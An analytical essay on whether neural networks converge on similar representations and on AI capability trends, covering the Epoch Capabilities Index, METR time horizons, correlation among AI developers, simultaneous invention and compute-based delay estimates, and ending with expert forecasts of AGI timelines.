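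Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the site bred new ones by mutating the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train networks of the same architecture to draw the same pictures. The trained networks produced almost identical images, but their internal units differed from those of the evolved networks. In the evolved network that drew a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. Similar changes to the trained network distorted the picture without altering any one recognisable part.

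Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' structure a fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if the network handles one regularity in several unconnected pieces, for example by drawing the two halves of a symmetrical face separately, and entangled if features that ought to be independent affect one another. The researchers hypothesise that large models have this problem too, and that it makes them worse at generalising, creating and learning new things.

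The evidence for that hypothesis is limited. The main comparison covers three pictures drawn by tiny networks, and each network learned only one picture, whereas Huh and colleagues expect convergence from training on many tasks. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the optimiser. Picbreeder's visitors usually had no fixed target and kept whatever looked interesting, while the networks trained by gradient descent had to copy a finished image. This open-ended selection, which resembles the novelty search that Lehman and Stanley had developed earlier, could explain the difference. The experiment does prove that networks can behave identically without having similar representations.

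### Which features recur

Some features appear in many networks. Vision models often develop units in their early layers that respond to edges at particular angles, as animals' visual systems do. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which researchers connected the first layers of one vision network to the later layers of another through a small trained link. The combined network still worked well, even when the two original networks had learned from different sets of images, and early layers were easier to exchange than later ones. Huh and colleagues also cite the discovery of "Rosetta neurons", individual units that respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models.

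Language models trained separately share few individual neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had counterparts in the other models that were consistently active on the same text. The neurons with counterparts usually had a clear interpretation.

Relations between inputs recur across networks much more reliably than individual units do. Shi and colleagues compared Pythia models with 410 million weights, trained from different seeds, by measuring how much an input's nearest neighbours in one model overlapped with those in another. Each time they doubled the number of inputs, the typical overlap fell by less than 1 per cent, compared with about 14 per cent for pairs of different vision models and about a third for pairs of a vision model and a language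 model. Models that differ only in their seed therefore agree on fine distinctions about as well as on coarse ones.

Features that combine many units may also recur more often than single units. Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each representation as a short list of active features. The rewritten representations were often more similar across vision and language models than the originals. In a separate comparison of language models with models designed to represent text, common words had more similar representations than rare ones. The results suggest that the error in a word's representation is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the word's frequency, so a word four times as common has about half the error. This agrees with the finding that predictions of common words converge first across seeds.

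### From representations to capabilities

Better models tend to be more alike. Huh and colleagues found that language models whose neighbours matched a vision model's more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. But larger models do better on most tests, so scale could increase both similarity and ability without either causing the other.

Similar representations can also lead to different answers. Usama and Chang found that average CKA between models was 0.906 on questions where the models gave the same answer and 0.951 where their answers differed. They also trained a simple classifier to predict from each layer whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before the layer where this classifier began to do better than chance, and 0.274 after it. The models therefore seem to be more similar in how they encode a question than in how they answer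 it.

Models were more alike on the mathematics problems that most of them solved than on those that most of them failed, while the opposite was true for science questions and common misconceptions. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and nobody has tested it on other subjects with few correct methods, such as formal logic.

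*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises the philosophical objection that similarity does not show what a representation is about. If a unit is active for dogs, but also for horses in poor light, its activity alone does not settle whether it represents dogs. Two networks could match perfectly and make the same mistake. Landau and Keren think the evidence fits a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

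Different representations do not imply different abilities either. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress an input into a code and then reconstruct it. Such a network can double a number in the code and halve it again during reconstruction, which changes the distances between codes but not the output. With ordinary gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs met the researchers' standard for agreement on neighbours or distances, however many examples they used. A penalty on large weights made agreement reliable once there were enough examples.

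Li and colleagues' results show that similarity and success can be only loosely related. They compared their other predictors with the one that planned best overall, which reached its goal in a simulated maze every time. The three predictors most similar to it succeeded in the maze 72 to 74 per cent of the time, and the least similar, the ResNet predictor, succeeded 76 per cent of the time. In an object-pushing task, however, the ResNet predictor succeeded only 26 per cent of the time, compared with 88 to 90 per cent for the same three.

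Similarity among strong models is also evidence only about the setups that succeeded, while the robustness claim covers all reasonable setups, including those that fail. If only one setup in a hundred produced a strong model, those strong models could still have identical representations. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and favour designs that suit existing hardware. These choices could make models alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

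Huh and colleagues nevertheless say their arguments are roughly consistent with the claim that scale is enough for high levels of intelligence. They add that some methods can scale more efficiently than others, so even complete convergence would not make all setups equally practical.

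## Trends across developers and what they imply for forecasts

Companies that build large AI models keep changing their architectures, data and training methods, and many have reached similar results. Some people take this as evidence that advanced AI arises under a wide range of training conditions. If progress depended on a few rare ingredients, we would expect it to stall when one recipe reached its limits and resume only after somebody found another.

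### The capability frontier

The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Any single test is informative only for a while, because weak models all score near 0 per cent and strong ones near 100. Epoch AI therefore fits an S-shaped curve to each test. A standard form is

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*E* − *b*))),

where *E* is the model's index, *b* is the difficulty of the test and *a* sets how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. If *b* is 150 and *a* is 0.2, a model with an index of 130 scores 2 per cent, one with 150 scores 50 and one with 170 scores 98. Harder tests take over where easier ones no longer separate the models. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and uses no information about time or compute, so it doesn't build a trend into the scores. The scale is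 arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, the best score rose from 136.6 for OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The rise was nearly linear, at 14 points a year. Newer models have since overtaken Fable 5, and Globaia, a website that uses Epoch AI's data, lists a record score of 174. However, Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122, compared with 126 in the September data, so the two sets of scores probably come from different versions of the index.

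GPT-4 led the index for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since then, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Of the 17 models that set a record after GPT-4 in the September data, only nine took the lead from another company, and all nine came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Some of these changes could be measurement error. Fable 5 beat the previous record by 0.8 points, but the 90 per cent interval for its score is more than six points wide.

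The table shows the eight developers with the highest scores by mid-August 2026. The last column is the time since any developer first released a model that scored at least as high.

| Developer | Best model | ECI | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5 |
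| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6 |

All eight passed the December 2025 record within about eight months. Other developers were much further behind. The best model from the French company Mistral, released in April 2026, scored 142.5, which OpenAI's o1 had exceeded 16 months earlier.

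Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, also follow closely. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, slightly longer than the three months in Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis. The average score gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year, so the size of the lag depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI also warns that some open-model developers may optimise more heavily for the tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics processor trail the frontier by a year or less.

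### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It records how long skilled people take to do each task and then has models attempt it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length, in human time, at which the model is likely to succeed half the time. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the horizon, the fitted curve has the form

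chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds at 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. The ECI implies a similar figure. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points roughly corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. But both measures rely heavily on tasks that a program can score, so they could share a bias.

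Time horizons are also hard to interpret. The people METR hires to do the tasks don't know the projects, so a two-hour task might take an experienced employee much less time. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do half of every kind of two-hour work. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

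Revisions to the tasks and methods have changed the figures too. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 of 33 models, with most new estimates falling within the earlier margins of error. In May it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), followed the addition of much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

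Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differed in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could exaggerate growth while models' horizons were within that range, but it cannot explain the growth after February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was already above 30 minutes.

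### Reading a steady trend

The ECI frontier has risen steadily, which is some evidence that progress doesn't depend on rare discoveries. If the 14 points a year came from 14-point breakthroughs arriving at random about once a year, 37 per cent of years would have no breakthrough and 26 per cent would have at least two. If they came from one-point improvements, also arriving at random, about three years in four would bring between 10 and 18 points. The actual record is closer to the second case. None of the 13 models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 is more than about 2.2 points from the straight line, although they came from three companies with different recipes.

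The frontier includes only the best model at any time, so one company's failure doesn't show up if another company succeeds. Smooth progress at the frontier therefore shows that the industry as a whole is resilient, but not that most training setups work. Steady growth in compute could also produce steady progress for developers who already have the essential ingredients, even if nobody could make progress without those ingredients.

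On the opposing reading, the gains from each method rise quickly and then level off, and the trend has continued because new methods were invented in time to keep the total rising. Progress would also look smooth on a chart in this case, but it would slow without another invention.

### Faster growth and reasoning models

The faster growth since 2024 tests these two readings because it coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to produce long reasoning like R1-Zero's. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

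Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated that the ECI began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024 and that METR's horizons began to grow 40 per cent faster in October. These dates are uncertain because the models that set records are few and unevenly spaced. If the ECI did speed up in April, reasoning models could not have caused it, because they were released five months later.

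Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, including a single straight line, an exponential and one that goes to infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the next six months. For the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests, two straight lines worked best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data don't settle how fast future growth will be.

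The same data give an estimate of how much time reasoning models saved. Non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year up to February 2025. At that rate, the frontier would have reached Fable 5's score in about 2029, three years later than it did. The estimate is rough because developers might have found other improvements or spent their compute differently. It still gives the invention reading considerable support, because one change in training seems to have produced gains that would have taken years at the earlier rate.

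It is less clear that this change was a rare invention. Reinforcement learning was decades old, and DeepSeek's experiments suggest that it produces long reasoning only when the base model is good enough. Earlier progress in pretraining may have made the method work, in which case many developers could have found it at about the same time. Within six months of o1-preview's release, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic had all released reasoning models that outscored it. However, they did not discover the method independently, because OpenAI had already announced that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning improved its results.

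The faster growth may also have depended on increases in reinforcement learning that cannot continue at the same rate. A commenter on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that developers could increase reinforcement learning quickly while it used little compute, and that growth should slow once it takes a large share. If it uses 4 per cent of a training budget, using ten times as much raises the whole budget by only 36 per cent, but the next tenfold increase multiplies the budget by 3.6. The commenter suggests that METR's 80 per cent horizons returned to their earlier rate of growth after OpenAI's o3, in April 2025. The ECI does not show such a slowdown, since it rose by about 15 points in the 14 months after o3.

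Progress may also have been narrower than these measures suggest. A fourth index in Epoch AI's comparison, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and cannot use external tools. Epoch AI notes that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. However, WeirdML also has too little early data to detect a change reliably. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers.

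More recently, AI systems may have started to speed up AI research. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it concluded that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate was very uncertain. It also cautioned that the earlier rate may have been unusually low and that the tests favour tasks that are easy to check.

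Outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence, because Anthropic removed much of what METR considered most useful. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, and no other change in the rate of progress, could explain the public models alone, but he finds this explanation untenable once unreleased models are included.

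### Whether developers are independent trials

Ten developers with similar results look like ten successful experiments, but they count as ten only if the results are independent. If *n* trials all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is as uncertain as the average of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent trials. With ten developers and an assumed correlation of 0.8, this is 10/8.2, or about 1.2. Adding developers hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25. With a correlation of 0.2, the same ten developers would count as 3.6 trials.

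The difference greatly affects how strongly success supports robustness. Suppose each developer has a 90 per cent chance of success if advanced capabilities arise robustly, and a 30 per cent chance if they do not. Each independent success then triples the odds in favour of robustness. Ten independent successes multiply the odds by about 59,000, whereas 1.2 trials multiply them by only about four.

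Nobody has measured this correlation, but it is probably high. Almost all leading language models use transformers or close relatives, and developers train them largely on the same public web text. Methods spread through published papers and staff who change employers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. Models are also trained on one another's outputs, either through deliberate distillation or because those outputs are on the web, as DeepSeek acknowledged about its own training data.

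Studies of errors support this suspicion. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the errors of large and accurate models were highly correlated even across companies and architectures. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

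The similarity extends to writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, reports that when 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of the answers compared it to a river or a weaver.

Shared errors can have causes other than shared training, though. Suppose two weak models both fail the same 40 four-option questions, choosing their wrong answers at random. Both are also marked wrong on four other questions, where they give the correct answer but the official answer is wrong. They agree on about 39 per cent of their 44 apparent errors. Two stronger models both fail just four of those 40 questions but are still marked wrong on the four with wrong official answers, so they agree on about 67 per cent of their eight apparent errors. Agreement has risen even though the models are no less independent. Some questions may also lead any capable system to the same wrong answer,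 whatever its training.

How correlated a forecaster should assume different companies' results are also depends on the question. The companies provide fairly independent evidence about whether engineers can follow a known training recipe, since each has to build its own systems. They provide far less evidence about whether a different recipe would work. Models such as Evo2, which was trained on DNA, provide more evidence about other recipes because they have less in common with the leading language models.

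### The argument from simultaneous invention

Another argument for robustness comes from the history of technology. In the 2025 essay *The future of AI is already written*, the AI company Mechanize argues that people discover technologies more than they design them, and that an invention becomes hard to avoid once its prerequisites exist. Independent inventors often arrive at the same idea. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876, and Charles Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way to produce aluminium in 1886. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases.

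If AI follows this pattern, no single inventor matters much. Someone else would soon have found the transformer, or something equivalent, if the researchers who invented it had chosen other careers. This supports the view that AI progress doesn't depend much on particular people or companies, which is the kind of robustness that matters most for a forecast that takes the rest of scientific progress as given.

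But a list of simultaneous inventions leaves out everything that nobody invented. Suppose the number of people who would find each possible invention in a given period varies at random around an average of one. Then 42 per cent of the inventions made have more than one inventor, but 37 per cent of all possible inventions have none. A long list of simultaneous inventions is therefore compatible with many long delays. People in ancient Mexico, for example, made small wheeled figures but apparently no wheeled vehicles, perhaps because they lacked animals to pull them.

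Simultaneous inventors also share prerequisites. Bell and Gray both knew about the telegraph, so their case shows that a telephone was likely in 1876, but it is not evidence of how likely the telegraph was. In AI, early publication also makes it harder to tell whether someone else would have made the same invention. Nobody had a reason to invent the transformer again after it appeared in 2017, so the lack of a second inventor does not show that the first was irreplaceable.

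### Turning compute multipliers into delays

If a substitute for some ingredient exists but needs *M* times as much compute, and available compute grows by a factor *g* each year, losing the ingredient causes a delay of

log *M*/log *g* years.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that LSTMs needed about 77 times as much compute as transformers at the scale of 2017. If compute grows fivefold a year, making up that difference would take about 2.7 years. At 4.1-fold growth, the rate they cite for notable models, it would take 3.1 years. Even a large difference in compute can therefore mean a short delay, which is why people who expect compute to keep growing quickly tend to care less about particular inventions.

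This calculation assumes that the multiplier stays constant, which is false if the two designs have different scaling exponents. With the exponents Gundlach and colleagues fitted, each year of fivefold growth adds nearly five months to the delay, so LSTMs would progress more slowly than transformers instead of trailing by a fixed time. A capability that transformers reached in 2017 would come 2.7 years late with LSTMs, and one they reached in 2026 would come about 6.2 years late. These dates extrapolate far beyond the experiments.

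Slower growth in compute also lengthens the delay. If compute grows fivefold for one more year and then by only 50 per cent a year, a 77-fold increase takes 7.7 years. If each year's growth factor is the square root of the previous one (5, then 2.2, then 1.5), total growth never exceeds 25-fold, so the substitute never catches up.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year in late 2026, up from $433 million in 2023, and estimates that it quadruples every year. At that rate, it would reach $640 billion a year after two more years. The growth depends on how well the models perform, since investors might have paid for much less compute if models had needed 77 times as much to reach the same performance.

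Better algorithms might not make up for slower growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues argue that growing compute, more than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms, because the largest improvements help more at larger scales. If they are right, slower growth in compute would also slow progress in algorithms.

Finally, no multiplier applies if an ingredient is missing and has no substitute. Suppose two forecasters accept the same charts and agree that advanced AI will arrive in five years if nothing is missing. They also agree that if something is missing, the chance of finding it is 3 per cent a year. One is 80 per cent confident that nothing is missing, so her median forecast is five years. The other is only 20 per cent confident, so his median is about 15 years.

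### What forecasters assume

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, gives great weight to METR's time horizons and assumes that AI systems will increasingly speed up AI research. If so, a missing ingredient need not cause a long delay, because AI systems could look for it faster than people can. METR's findings at Anthropic support this assumption, and Mowshowitz judges that the speed-up came several months earlier than in *AI 2027*. METR also saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, though Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion.

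The writer Ramez Naam doubts that the trend carries over to ordinary work. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. He finds that the length of real tasks AI could do at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Such data have their own bias, because employees may give better models harder tasks. But Epoch AI's trials of AI on its own work also support his doubt. None of the six models it tested in November, including the two at the top of the ECI, met its standard for employees.

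The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that progress has been fast but questions whether its sources can last. He argues that much of the recent improvement came from using more compute to run models, and that reinforcement learning gains little information from each long attempt. If he is right, developers have already made many of the improvements that need little compute, and further ones will need much more. His forecast therefore depends on how much compute further progress requires, and it could hold even if current methods lack no essential ingredient.

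Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that human-level intelligence requires systems that learn abstract models of the physical world and use them to plan, and that language models lack this ability. Rising ECI scores hardly count against this view, since he can accept that language models will keep improving at the tests they already do well. Tests of skills he expects them to lack are more relevant. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that AI systems struggled to learn from experience on a new benchmark that uses a complex board game. This fits LeCun's view, but more training of the same kind might still remove the weakness.

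The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts alongside forecasters with strong records. In its June 2026 report, the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. This differs from the *AI 2027* forecast partly because the survey's definition is demanding: AI must outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median also combines the estimates of people who think present methods are enough with those of people who think something is missing, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the disagreement is about what AGI requires and how much is about the speed of progress.
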